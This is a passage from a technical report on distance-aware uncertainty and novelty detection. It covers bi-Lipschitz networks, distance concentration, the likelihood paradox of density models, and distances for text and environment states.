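For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, M is about 10,800, more than three times as many numbers as a picture contains. With ε = 0.3, M falls to about 1,200. The formula gives enough dimensions, but far fewer can suffice, and for large photographs even 10,800 would be a reduction. Still, the survey *Manifold learning* (2023) similarly criticizes the corresponding bound for manifolds for requiring too many dimensions on large datasets to be useful.

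The reply's main weakness is that it covers only points on the manifold. If all the training pictures lay on a tabletop and the network kept only the two coordinates along the table, it would preserve every distance between them exactly. But it would give a picture one metre above the table the same features as the picture directly beneath it, however novel the higher picture was.

If the manifold consists of daytime pictures of cows and sheep, the horse is off it and the guarantee does not apply. If it consists of all photographs, the horse is on it, but the farmer's pictures cover only a small part of it. Pictures from a broken sensor would be off even this larger manifold.

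A random projection would handle this better than a trained network. The bound behind the formula applies to any new picture chosen independently of the projection. With 640 random directions, the projection would preserve the distances between a picture of a horse and all 50,000 training pictures to within 30%, with a probability of at least about 0.94. Reducing dimensions therefore does not have to make new kinds of pictures look familiar.

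The problem comes from learning which dimensions to drop. A trained network tends to drop directions that do not help separate its classes, and an unfamiliar input may differ from the training data mainly in those directions. A random projection avoids this problem because it is not learned, but for the same reason it also keeps the distance of 30 between the day and night pictures of the same cow.

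Even training that aims to keep information can merge distant inputs. Zhan and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on 20 points along a V-shaped curve. The plain autoencoders gave overlapping codes to the two arms of the V. This could happen even when every training point had a distinct code, because the regions around those points could still overlap. Zhan and colleagues propose penalizing pairs of points that are far apart on the manifold but close in code. Training a classifier puts even less pressure on the network to keep such points apart.

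### Which differences survive

We can infer from the frequency account which changes a distance-preserving network is likely to react to. Suppose we brighten every pixel by 0.2 in one copy of a picture and add a fine checkerboard that alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 to another. Both copies are equally far from the original in Euclidean distance. Blurring fully preserves the brightening, which is entirely low-frequency, but removes the checkerboard.

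Changes in lighting, overall colour, large shadows and the broad layout of a scene are of the same kind as the brightening. For most classification tasks these are nuisances. Nightfall is almost exactly the kind of change that the account predicts a network will preserve. The difference between a horse and a brown cow may be partly coarse, such as the outline of the body, but some of it is in the shape of the head or the texture of the coat. An animal 8 pixels wide in a 32-pixel picture is 2 pixels wide in the thumbnail. The constraint would then protect the difference in lighting, which the farmer wants the network to ignore, but not the difference between the animals.

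A strided convolution can keep fine detail, even when the architecture does not protect it, by storing it in an extra channel before the deletion. In the striped row from above, a second filter could compute half the difference between each pixel and its right-hand neighbour. After the deletion, this channel reads 1, 1, 1 for the stripes and 0, 0, 0 for the plain row. Smith and colleagues miss this possibility because they analyse one channel at a time. Whether the network uses such a channel depends on training. Wool is a fine texture that separates sheep from cows, so training on the labels favours a channel that detects it, but not one that detects whatever separates a cow's coat from a horse's.

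There is less reason to expect networks to preserve layout than lighting. Many classifiers end by averaging each channel over all positions. By the same reasoning, only the zero frequency is certain to pass through this step, and a single average per channel contains no information about where things are in the picture.

### Newer bi-Lipschitz networks

Research since 2021 has improved control of the lower and upper factors but has not removed the limit on dimensions. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* builds layers with certified lower and upper factors and compares them with SNGP at equal bounds. On the two-crescent test used for SNGP, the new network's uncertainty surface could follow the data very closely as the allowed distortion grew. For images, the certified layers replace SNGP's three groups of residual layers. The certificate cannot cover the whole network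 if anything between or after the certified layers reduces dimensions.

*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) sets the factors directly and uses the resulting network in DUQ. Its image test for uncertainty compares FashionMNIST with digits and letters, a small test by current standards.

Newer papers still use the residual argument. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) states it with the cap below 1 that the lower bound requires. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) calls spectral normalisation sufficient for residual networks, but encodes inputs into a low-dimensional space. When that space has fewer dimensions than the input, Theorem 1 rules out the guarantee for the full input space.

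### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also add a computed change to their input at each layer. Some do not reduce the number of dimensions until late in the network. For example, a vision transformer of the common base size cuts a 224 × 224 photograph into 196 patches of 768 numbers and keeps 768 numbers for each patch until the classifier reads out its final features.

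The cap is harder to achieve. The change comes from attention, which replaces each vector in the sequence with a weighted average of transformed vectors. Attention derives the weights from products of pairs of vectors. The product of a vector with itself grows with the square of its length, so its slope has no upper limit. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2021 proof that standard attention has no finite stretch factor over all inputs. Capping the weight matrices therefore does not produce a c below 1, and without such a c, the lower factor 1 − c does not apply.

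Bounding the inputs only partly helps. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses a result that, when the inputs are bounded, the stretch factor grows with the square root of the sequence length, so a text a hundred times as long has a factor ten times as large. Replacing the product with a squared distance makes the factor independent of the size of the inputs, but not of the sequence length.

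The position of layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its spread, also matters. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) shows that a layer keeps an additive copy of its input if it normalises before attention, but not if it normalises after the addition. The original transformer normalises after the addition, and so does BERT, the model in SNGP's language experiment. Layer normalisation also merges inputs. For example, it maps both (1, −1) and (2, −2) to (1, −1), if we ignore the small constant added to avoid division by zero. The residual argument therefore does not apply to BERT's hidden layers, whatever their weights.

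Engineers have tried to build transformers with an upper bound throughout. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) removes layer normalisation, changes the shortcuts so that they no longer double the bound at every layer, and scales up to a model with 145 million parameters. The method reached high performance only with a looser constraint. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such work, finds that no transformer has a robustness certificate comparable to those of convolutional networks, and considers the technique more useful for stable training than for certification. All of this work is about smoothness, which does not prevent collapse on its own.

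Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) come closest to a lower bound for language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They prove that transformer language models send different texts to different internal representations, and they found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. They also reconstructed the exact input text from the hidden activations. A model with a limited context can receive only finitely many texts, so some positive lower factor exists on that set. The proof does not give the size of this factor, and the representations of two different texts can still be much too close for a distance-based detector to separate.

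## Is Euclidean distance between images a measure of novelty?

If a greyscale picture of 32 × 32 pixels has alternating one-pixel-wide columns of black (value 0) and white (value 1), moving the pattern sideways by one pixel changes all 1,024 pixels by 1. The Euclidean distance between the two pictures is therefore √1,024 = 32. Pasting an object over an 8 × 8 patch of the original picture, so that each pixel in the patch changes by 1, gives a distance of √64 = 8. The shift produces four times the distance, even though only the object adds new content.

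A picture with values between 0 and 1 can be at most 32 from the original, so the shifted stripes are as far away as possible. A plain grey picture is 16 away, and television static, with a random value at each pixel, is about 18.5 away. A detector that ranked pictures by this distance would flag the shifted stripes before the grey picture or the static. In the earlier notation, the stripes give Dn/Ds = 4, so a network needs a ratio L2/L1 above 4 to put the two changes in the right order.

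Photographs are smoother than stripes, so a small shift changes them less, but the problem remains. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas et al., 2025) points out that a shift can put two pictures with the same content far apart, and that pictures with different content can lie close together.

### Distance concentration

The number of pixels causes a separate difficulty. Suppose CIFAR-10 images were uniformly random points in the 3,072-dimensional unit cube. In each coordinate, the squared difference between two points has mean 1/6 and variance 7/180. Summed over 3,072 independent coordinates, the squared distance has mean 512 and a standard deviation of about 11, so the distance is about 22.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.24. Given 50,000 such points, a new random point would be only about 9% farther from the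 farthest than from the nearest, an effect called distance concentration.

*When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) proves a general version. Let d be the distance from a query to a random data point in m dimensions, and divide dᵖ by its average, for some fixed p > 0. Suppose the variance of this ratio tends to 0 as m grows. Then, for any fixed number of data points and any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest tends to 1. This holds because the ratio tends to 1 for every data point, so the smallest and largest ratios do too. For the cube, with p = 2, the variance is 1.4/m, which meets the condition.

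In their simulations with a million random points, the effect set in at low dimensions. The farthest point was roughly ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

Some distances concentrate less than others. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, studied the relative contrast, which is the difference between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest. For uniform data in m dimensions, it falls as 1/√m under every norm they considered, but it is about 29% higher for Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences, than for Euclidean distance. They therefore recommended Manhattan distance for high-dimensional data. But higher contrast does not make a distance reflect meaning. In Manhattan distance the shifted stripes lie 1,024 away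 and the pasted object 64, so the shift, which should be the smaller change, is now 16 times as large.

### Why photographs keep some contrast

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so photographs behave as if they had far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Beyer and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which all coordinates of a point are equal. The points then lie on a line, and their distances don't concentrate no matter how many coordinates they have.

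A simple model shows how much correlation matters. If pictures follow a Gaussian distribution with variance λᵢ in direction i, the squared distance between two of them satisfies

variance / mean² = 2 Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)².

With 3,072 equal variances, the standard deviation is 2.6% of the mean. If one direction, such as overall brightness, carries half of the total variance and the other directions share the rest equally, the standard deviation is 71% of the mean.

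The contrast in distance then comes almost entirely from brightness. Ding and colleagues argue that images in pixel space tend to cluster by colour, luminance and texture, which makes new content hard to detect. Because pixels are correlated, the distances between the farmer's images vary widely, but they mostly separate day from night.

In their one experiment with pictures, Beyer and colleagues reduced each of about 13,500 images to a colour histogram of 64 numbers. For 15% of the queries, at least half of the collection lay within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour. Most queries therefore had some contrast between near and far images, though far less than points in two or three dimensions would have.

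Concentration of distances also harms novelty detection less than it harms nearest-neighbour search. Detection only requires checking whether a picture is farther away than usual. If the distances for familiar pictures are all within a few tenths of 22.6, a picture at 24 stands out clearly.

A worse problem is that unfamiliar pictures can be closer to the training data than usual. Suppose the training data fill the cube evenly, and a new kind of point has coordinates spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. The mean squared distance from a new point to a training point is 320, compared with 512 between two training points, so by this measure the new points are more typical than the training data.

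### House numbers and density models

This happens with photographs too, and researchers came across it while studying density. A density model learns how probable each region of pixel space is under the training data, and an old proposal for detecting novelty is to flag any input with low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea on Glow, a normalising flow. Such a network f turns a picture x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size, without losing information, and training makes z look like Gaussian noise. The density of the picture follows from

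log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the last term records how much f stretches volumes near x.

They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits in favour of house numbers. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, and two other types of generative model made the same mistakes. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and pictures of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

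Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, report an AUROC below 0.1 for detecting house numbers this way, far worse than guessing. Reversing the score would fix this case but cause errors when the datasets are swapped, because a Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs the lower likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the failure to the variance of the datasets. They approximated the log density near the average picture by a quadratic function. For a Glow variant in which the stretching term is the same for every picture, this function curves downwards whatever the weights are, so if two datasets have the same average, the one with the smaller variance is more likely. The house numbers in SVHN vary less than the photographs in CIFAR-10, with a total pixel variance of 155.9 against 189.2, and they conclude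 that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They also found that moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets. They call the approximation crude, and it assumes equal averages.

Euclidean distance can be predicted from the same variances. If two datasets have the same average picture, the mean squared distance between a picture from one and a picture from the other is the sum of their total variances. The table applies this to CIFAR-10, assuming that every average picture is mid-grey except the black frame's. Each typical distance is the square root of the mean squared distance.

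| New picture | Typical distance to a CIFAR-10 photograph |
|---|---|
| Plain mid-grey | 13.8 |
| House number | 18.6 |
| Another CIFAR-10 photograph | 19.5 |
| Television static | 21.1 |
| Black frame | 30.9 |

On this calculation, images of house numbers are closer to the CIFAR-10 photographs than new CIFAR-10 photographs are. The averages of the two datasets are not exactly equal, but they would have to differ by about 27 of 256 grey levels at a typical pixel to cancel this result. The largest difference Nalisnick and colleagues found at any position was below 38, so a typical difference of 27 is unlikely.

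The mean squared distance to the training data is also d(x, D) in the 2020 definition of distance awareness. With pixel distance, a model that followed this definition exactly would on average be more certain about house numbers than about new photographs of its own classes. This agrees with the view of Postels and colleagues that Euclidean distance may explain some weak results of distance-preserving networks. The distance to the nearest training image may not behave like the average, and it can't be determined from the variances alone.

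### Later explanations

One explanation attributes the failure to the data, so that even a perfect model would make the mistake. Let P be the distribution of the training pictures, Q that of the other pictures and p the model. The average log-likelihoods then differ by

E_P[log p(x)] − E_Q[log p(x)] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + S(Q) − S(P).

Here KL measures the mismatch between a distribution and the model, and is 0 for a perfect fit. S is the entropy, which is low for simple, smooth pictures. Even a perfect model assigns higher likelihood on average to the unfamiliar pictures if their entropy is lower than that of the training pictures by more than KL(Q‖p). *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this failure occurs particularly when the new data are simpler than the training data.

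Kim and Yoon tested this account by adding random noise to the house numbers. The AUROC rose towards 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than three grey levels out of 256. Noise of that size adds about 0.3 to a mean squared distance of 345, so Euclidean distance barely changes, while density detects the noise almost perfectly. The house numbers were as legible as before, so the model was responding to texture rather than content.

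In a more extreme experiment, Kim and Yoon gave the model only noise. They made the noise stronger the less a picture resembled the training pictures, as measured by a separate pretrained network. Detection worked about as well as when they added the noise to the picture, and here all the information about the picture's novelty came from the pretrained network.

A second explanation is that a high-dimensional distribution can have its highest density where almost no samples fall. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, for example, is densest at the origin, but nearly all its samples lie about 55 away from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes flagging pictures whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. This test caught the unfamiliar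 pictures in several of the hard cases. A distance-based detector could likewise treat an unusually small average distance as suspicious, but it would then not meet the definition of distance awareness, which requires uncertainty to rise steadily with distance.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, set out to explain why a model never generates the images to which it assigns the highest likelihood. A region's probability is its density times its volume. Halving every edge of a 3,072-dimensional cube divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷², so a region can have an enormous density and still contain almost no probability. The paper shows that this can happen around data confined to a surface of few dimensions, and its detector combines the likelihood with an estimate of the surface's local dimension.

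None of these explanations has settled the question. *Resultant* (2024), a paper on unsupervised detection, lists background pixels, contrast and high frequencies among the other proposed causes, and notes that image complexity cannot explain failures between datasets of similar complexity.

Newer, more expressive density models haven't solved the problem either. Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it still rated house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images. When they trained the same kind of model on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier, it ranked the two datasets correctly.

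They then compared encoders using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as the familiar data and four other datasets as the unfamiliar data. Scoring novelty by distance to near neighbours in feature space gave an average AUROC of 0.67 for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, and 0.87 for DINO, which learns to give similar features to altered copies of one picture. Both encoders have the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, so the training objective probably accounts for most of the difference.

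### Learned distances and human judgement

One way to improve on pixel distance is to measure distance in the features of a trained network and check the result against human judgements of similarity. LPIPS, a widely used example, takes a weighted Euclidean distance between two pictures' activations in several layers of an image classification network, with weights fitted to human judgements. The usual test set, BAPPS, contains about 484,000 such judgements, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). In its main task, people choose which of two distorted versions of a small picture looks more like the original.

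*JLD* (2026) compares 17 distances with human quality scores, using pairs of distorted copies of the same original. Its most informative test uses 24,623 pairs in which the two copies differ by less than 0.25 decibels in PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error. This means that their Euclidean distances from the original differ by less than 3%. PSNR agreed with the human scores on 48.7% of these pairs, which is about chance, as expected from how the pairs were selected. LPIPS agreed on 65.3%, a learned distance named DISTS on 74.4%, and the paper's new method on 76.0%. People therefore see consistent differences between images that Euclidean distance treats as nearly equal, and learned features capture many of those differences.

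This evidence covers only distorted copies of one picture, whereas novelty concerns pictures of different things. Measures also match people's judgments less well on less controlled material. *CLPIPS* (2026), which adapts LPIPS to individual users, cites a finding that when people regenerate an image from a text prompt, existing measures match their rankings only moderately.

Distances that agree well with the same benchmark can also differ a lot on other distortions. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, compared four models of early human vision, all fitted to human ratings of distorted pictures. They searched for two distortions on which the models disagreed most, then rescaled the pair for each model so that the model was equally sensitive to both. For two of the models, one of the rescaled distortions was obvious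 and the other invisible. They judged visibility by inspection, without running a new experiment with observers.

People's judgements of similarity also depend on which aspect of the images they compare. Two pictures can be alike in colour and different in subject, and *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) criticises pixel distance, LPIPS and newer measures for reducing all such aspects to a single number. It instead collects judgements for a named aspect and lets a text prompt select the aspect. A farmer who wants to know the species could ask for similarity of subject, under which the night-time cow is close to the daytime one, but the farmer would have to know in advance which aspect matters.

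### What Euclidean distance does well

Euclidean distance needs no labels or training, so it makes no assumption about the task. It cannot lose whatever distinguishes a horse, as a trained classifier's features can, because only identical images have a distance of 0. However, it assumes that every pixel matters equally and independently of its neighbours, which is why it fails on the stripes.

It also detects some obvious changes. In the table, an all-black frame, as from a camera with its lens covered, is more than one and a half times as far from a typical photograph as another photograph is. Static is only slightly farther than another photograph, so a detector would often miss it. The detector would also rate plain grey images from a faulty camera as more familiar than photographs from a working one.

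Density models of pixels suit some faults better, as the experiment with noisy house numbers suggests. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, used one to detect faults such as noise and blur. They trained a flow to model the fine detail of a picture given its coarse content, and they report accurate detection on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, they define a semantic shift as a change in the coarse content, so nightfall would count as one.

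The strongest argument for Euclidean distance is that very small distances do imply similar pictures. If two CIFAR-10-sized pictures are 1 apart, their values differ by a root mean square of 0.018, which is under five grey levels out of 256. If the whole difference is in one place, the pictures differ in a single colour value at a single pixel. Feather and colleagues recall the well-known finding that changes invisible to people can make a network misclassify a picture. The pictures are still alike in those cases and the network is wrong, so the upper bound L2 is justified for changes of this size.

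Few new pictures come that close to a training picture. Random camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 at each pixel is enough to put two shots of the same motionless scene about 1.6 apart. Beyer and colleagues observe that staying within a fixed small distance becomes harder with every added dimension. The farmer could use pixel distance to recognise near-duplicates of labelled pictures. But the night-time cow and the horse are both far from every training picture, so pixel distance would not be a reliable way to tell which one needs a person's attention.

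## What would distance mean for text and for the states of an environment?

A network receives a photograph as a fixed-length list of numbers, so any two photographs have a Euclidean distance between them, though it can be misleading. A sentence is a sequence of symbols, so it has no Euclidean distance to other sentences until someone chooses a way to turn sentences into numbers.

To a nurse, "give 5 mg" and "administer five milligrams" mean the same thing, while "give 50 mg" means ten times the dose. The table compares three simple distances. The first two are edit distances, which count the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements, of characters or of whole words, needed to turn one text into the other. The last row uses the Euclidean distance between the texts' word counts, with one coordinate for each word in the vocabulary.

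| Distance from "give 5 mg" | to "give 50 mg" | to "administer five milligrams" |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 1 | 20 |
| Word edits | 1 | 3 |
| Euclidean, on word counts | 1.41 | 2.45 |

The overdose is closer than the paraphrase under all three distances. With character edits, Dn/Ds is 20, so an extractor could reverse the order only if L2/L1 were above 20.

Word counts also ignore order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are 0 apart. With word counts, any two different words are equally far apart, so "5" is as far from "five" as from "50". The index numbers that a language model assigns to its tokens (words or pieces of words) are arbitrary labels, so the differences between them don't measure distance either. Token 100 is not between tokens 90 and 110 in meaning the way a grey level of 100 is between 90 and 110 in brightness.

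### Why Lipschitz bounds lose their meaning

*Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why Lipschitz conditions do not carry over to language. First, language has no distance of its own. Second, any distance imposed on it has to depend on the task, since "I am happy" and "I am sad" have the same label when the task is to identify sentence structure but different labels when it is to identify sentiment. Third, the transformer has no finite stretch factor.

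The second reason also applies to photographs, as the example of the two farmers with different tasks showed. The third reason is weaker than it sounds, because only finitely many texts fit into a model's context, and every function on a finite set of texts has some finite stretch factor.

An image can change by an arbitrarily small amount, but the smallest possible change to a text is one edit. That edit may be a harmless typing error, or it may change a dose from "5" to "50", a tenfold overdose. If the upper factor L2 is small enough to make the features ignore the typing error, it also forces the features of the two doses together.

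The lower bound has the opposite weakness, since it can hold trivially. If we set the distance between any two different texts to 1, every extractor that never gives two texts the same features is bi-Lipschitz, with L1 equal to its smallest feature distance and L2 to its largest. The result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that ordinary transformer language models already meet this condition. The condition doesn't determine whether the overdose or the paraphrase is farther from the original text in feature space.

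Sun and colleagues propose a replacement that needs no distance between inputs. It compares the model's loss on two examples with the distance between their hidden representations. For a text x with label y and a hidden layer h, they define the volatility as

σ(x, y) = average over (x′, y′) of |loss(x, y) − loss(x′, y′)| / d(h(x), h(x′)),

where (x′, y′) follows the data distribution and d is a distance in the hidden layer. They call a model knowledge continuous if the average volatility over the data is below a chosen limit. If the losses on two texts are 0.1 and 2.1, the pair contributes 4 when the hidden representations are 0.5 apart, and only 0.2 when they are 10 apart.

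They show that this property bounds, in probability, how much the loss changes under a shift in the hidden representation. They also argue that it need not reduce the range of functions a model can learn, which would remove one drawback of strict Lipschitz caps.

However, the property does not make a model distance-aware. The average is over the data distribution, so unfamiliar texts hardly affect it. Sun and colleagues intend this because some inputs, such as a random identifier string in a sentiment task, have no right answer. But a novelty detector is meant to flag such inputs. Volatility is also low for a text whose hidden representation is far from all others, because the large distance is in the denominator, whereas a distance-aware model should be most uncertain about such a text.

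### What the constraint attaches to in a language model

A language model first looks up a learned vector for each token, which turns a text into a sequence of vectors. Euclidean distance first becomes available at this step. Comparing two sequences position by position has the same problem as the shifted stripes, because adding "please" at the front moves every later word by one place. A cap on the hidden layers would at best preserve this position-wise distance.

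The model then condenses the sequence into a single vector for the whole text. Since Liu and colleagues applied their cap only near BERT's output, their method can at most preserve distances between these vectors. If BERT gives "5 mg" and "50 mg" nearly the same vector, the cap does not restore the difference.

Liu and colleagues point out that sentence encoders are meant to produce vectors whose cosine similarity reflects similarity of meaning. If the vectors have length 1, Euclidean distance ranks pairs from most to least similar in the same order, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v). The distance reflects only the kind of similarity that the encoder learned. Two prescriptions for the same drug at different doses are close in topic, so an encoder trained on topical similarity may not separate them by much.

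Their test used requests to a chatbot that offers 150 services, and the detector had to flag requests for anything else. The AUROC was 0.897 for plain BERT, 0.922 with the cap alone, 0.941 with the Gaussian process layer alone and 0.969 with both. An ensemble of BERT models reached 0.964. SNGP's accuracy on ordinary requests was 96.6%, against 96.5% for plain BERT.

The cap therefore added about 0.03 with either output layer. But the unfamiliar requests differed from the familiar ones mainly in what the user wanted. The test did not measure whether the detector would also flag customers' requests for the same services in a different style.

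### New topics and new sources

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) tested both kinds of change. They divide a text's features into semantic ones, which depend on the label, and background ones, which do not. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. A background shift is close to what this report calls a covariate shift.

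They compared two scores: the confidence of a fine-tuned classifier, RoBERTa, and the perplexity of a fine-tuned language model, GPT-2. Low confidence counted as a sign of unfamiliar text. Perplexity is high when the model gives the successive tokens low probabilities. Both models had between 110 and 120 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the results are best treated as historical.

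Consider a toy model in which each text is a point with 40 semantic and 160 background coordinates, and the two classes are Gaussian clouds with the same background average. The best classifier gives the background coordinates zero weight, so its confidence does not change however far they move, but the density does. If every background coordinate moves by 0.5, the average squared distance to the nearest class centre rises from 200 to 240. Since the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 20, a density detector would reach an AUROC of about 0.90, while a confidence detector would stay at 0.5.

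The results on real text mostly followed this pattern. The table gives the AUROC of both scores for seven of the 22 dataset pairs.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Wikipedia, four classes | Wikipedia, ten other classes | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 |
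| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from another domain (RTE) | 0.946 | 0.787 |
| Film reviews | Film reviews, minimally edited to reverse the verdict | 0.535 | 0.637 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs that test antonyms | 0.045 | 0.553 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs that test numerical reasoning | 0.275 | 0.758 |

The sentence pairs come from tasks in which the classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Confidence did better on both tests with new topics or classes, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 tests with a new source.

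But a high score on a new source is not always desirable. The classifier trained on film reviews got 94.4% of the business reviews right, slightly more than the 93.8% it got on film reviews. Perplexity flagged nearly all the business reviews as unfamiliar, so a person would have had to check texts that the classifier handles well. Flags were useful on the move from SNLI to RTE, where accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%. Perplexity was almost equally high in both cases, whereas confidence was much better at detecting RTE, where the classifier was failing, than the business reviews. Confidence is therefore the better guide here to whether the classifier can be trusted, even though it has the lower AUROC on both tests.

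The last three rows resemble the problem of the two doses. Neither score did well on reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the verdict. The edited reviews are still ordinary film reviews, and a good classifier would label them correctly, so the low scores are not necessarily a failure.

The antonym test is more worrying because its AUROC of 0.045 means that the language model rated an antonym pair as more normal than an ordinary pair about 95% of the time. Each antonym pair repeats most of its first sentence, and language models give repeated text a high probability. Appending "and true is true" five times to a sentence had a similar effect, with an AUROC of 0.196. The cause is similar to that of the house-number result, where a density model gave simple images a higher probability than the photographs it had trained on.

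Arora and colleagues also tried models about three times as large. The larger classifier was much better at detecting a change of review source, but hardly different at detecting new topics. They suggest that its representation had kept some background features. If so, larger models may unintentionally be less invariant to the source of a text, and confidence would raise more false alarms on new sources as models grow.

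### Physical measurements

Euclidean distance is a reasonable choice for some environments. Suppose a robot mower's state consists of three numbers: its position along a field, its heading and its battery charge. Each number measures something physical, and small changes usually have small consequences.

The numbers still need a common scale. Moving 3 metres changes the first coordinate by 3, or by 300 if the designer records centimetres, while losing 10 percentage points of charge changes the third by 10, so the choice of unit decides which change is larger. A common remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the training data. If the standard deviations are 6 metres and 20 points, both changes have size 0.5. Angles need a further correction, because headings of 359° and 1° are only 2° apart but their values differ by 358. Replacing the angle with its sine and cosine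 solves this.

Scaling does not account for obstacles. Two positions on either side of a hedge may be 20 centimetres apart but a long drive from each other.

In *Draining Fictitious Knots*, Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026) define distance awareness directly on such inputs. They require uncertainty to rise with the distance to the nearest selected training point. Using this distance instead of the average distance that Liu and colleagues use avoids the problem of gaps between clusters. To test an estimator, they check at random points whether its uncertainty rises in the direction away from the nearest selected point. The share of points that pass, called the sampled distance-awareness, is about 50% for an estimator unrelated to distance.

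The model is a spline network. A spline is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. The network applies a separate spline to each input coordinate and adds the results. An earlier method, DAREK, bounds the error of each spline. The bound is zero at the knots if the spline fits the data there, and positive between them. Adding up the bounds for the separate coordinates causes a problem.

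Suppose the mower had low charge near the shed at one training point and high charge at the far end of the field at another, with scaled position and charge of (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The position spline then has knots at −1 and 1, and the charge spline has knots at 0 and 2. The total bound is therefore also zero at (1, 0), where the mower is at the far end with low charge, although the nearest training point is 2 away. Ataei and colleagues call such points fictitious knots. With m knots in each of n dimensions, only m of the mⁿ grid points are real knots. For 15 knots and 100 dimensions, that is about one in 10¹¹⁶.

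Their correction, called drainage, computes a second quantity proportional to the distance from the nearest real knot. Outside a small box around each real knot, the method returns the larger of this quantity and the original bound. The table shows the sampled distance-awareness before and after drainage for the one-layer network.

| Method | Two dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| DAREK | 84.3% | 96.3% |
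| DAREK with drainage | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 99.6% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 44.9% | 52.1% |

The ensemble's result shows that averaging networks does not produce distance awareness by itself. The gain from drainage is less informative, because a quantity built to rise with distance will pass a test of whether uncertainty rises with distance. The test does not measure whether errors also grow with distance.

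The first dataset comes from the function sin(x₁)cos(x₂) on a square. The second consists of face photographs that Ataei and colleagues reduced to 100 numbers each with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Neither contains physical measurements, so the case for Euclidean distance on scaled measurements rests mainly on what the coordinates mean, and less on these experiments.

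### Cameras and the noisy TV

If the mower observes the field through a camera, all the problems of pixel distance return. Randomness adds another, which researchers who reward agents for finding new situations call the noisy TV problem. Suppose the camera sees a television showing static, where each frame is a 32 × 32 picture of random grey values between 0 and 1. Two such frames are about 13 apart. Even after a million frames, the next one is still about 12 away from the nearest earlier frame. Pasting a new object over an 8 × 8 patch of a still scene, as in the earlier example, gives a distance of at most 8, which drops to 0 once the agent has seen the object. An agent that seeks out distant frames would therefore prefer the television to anything else, however long it watched.

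Replacing distance with prediction error does not help. Some agents get a reward whenever they predict the next frame badly, so that they explore what they have not yet learned. The best prediction for static is a uniform mid-grey, which leaves an average squared error of 1/12 per pixel, or about 85 summed over the frame, however long the agent trains.

This uncertainty is aleatoric, but a distance-aware model that uses pixel distance treats it as epistemic. Moving clouds and grass in the wind cause a milder version of the same problem outdoors. The mower whose state is three measured numbers avoids the problem only because its designer left the sky out of the state.

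### Comparing states by their consequences

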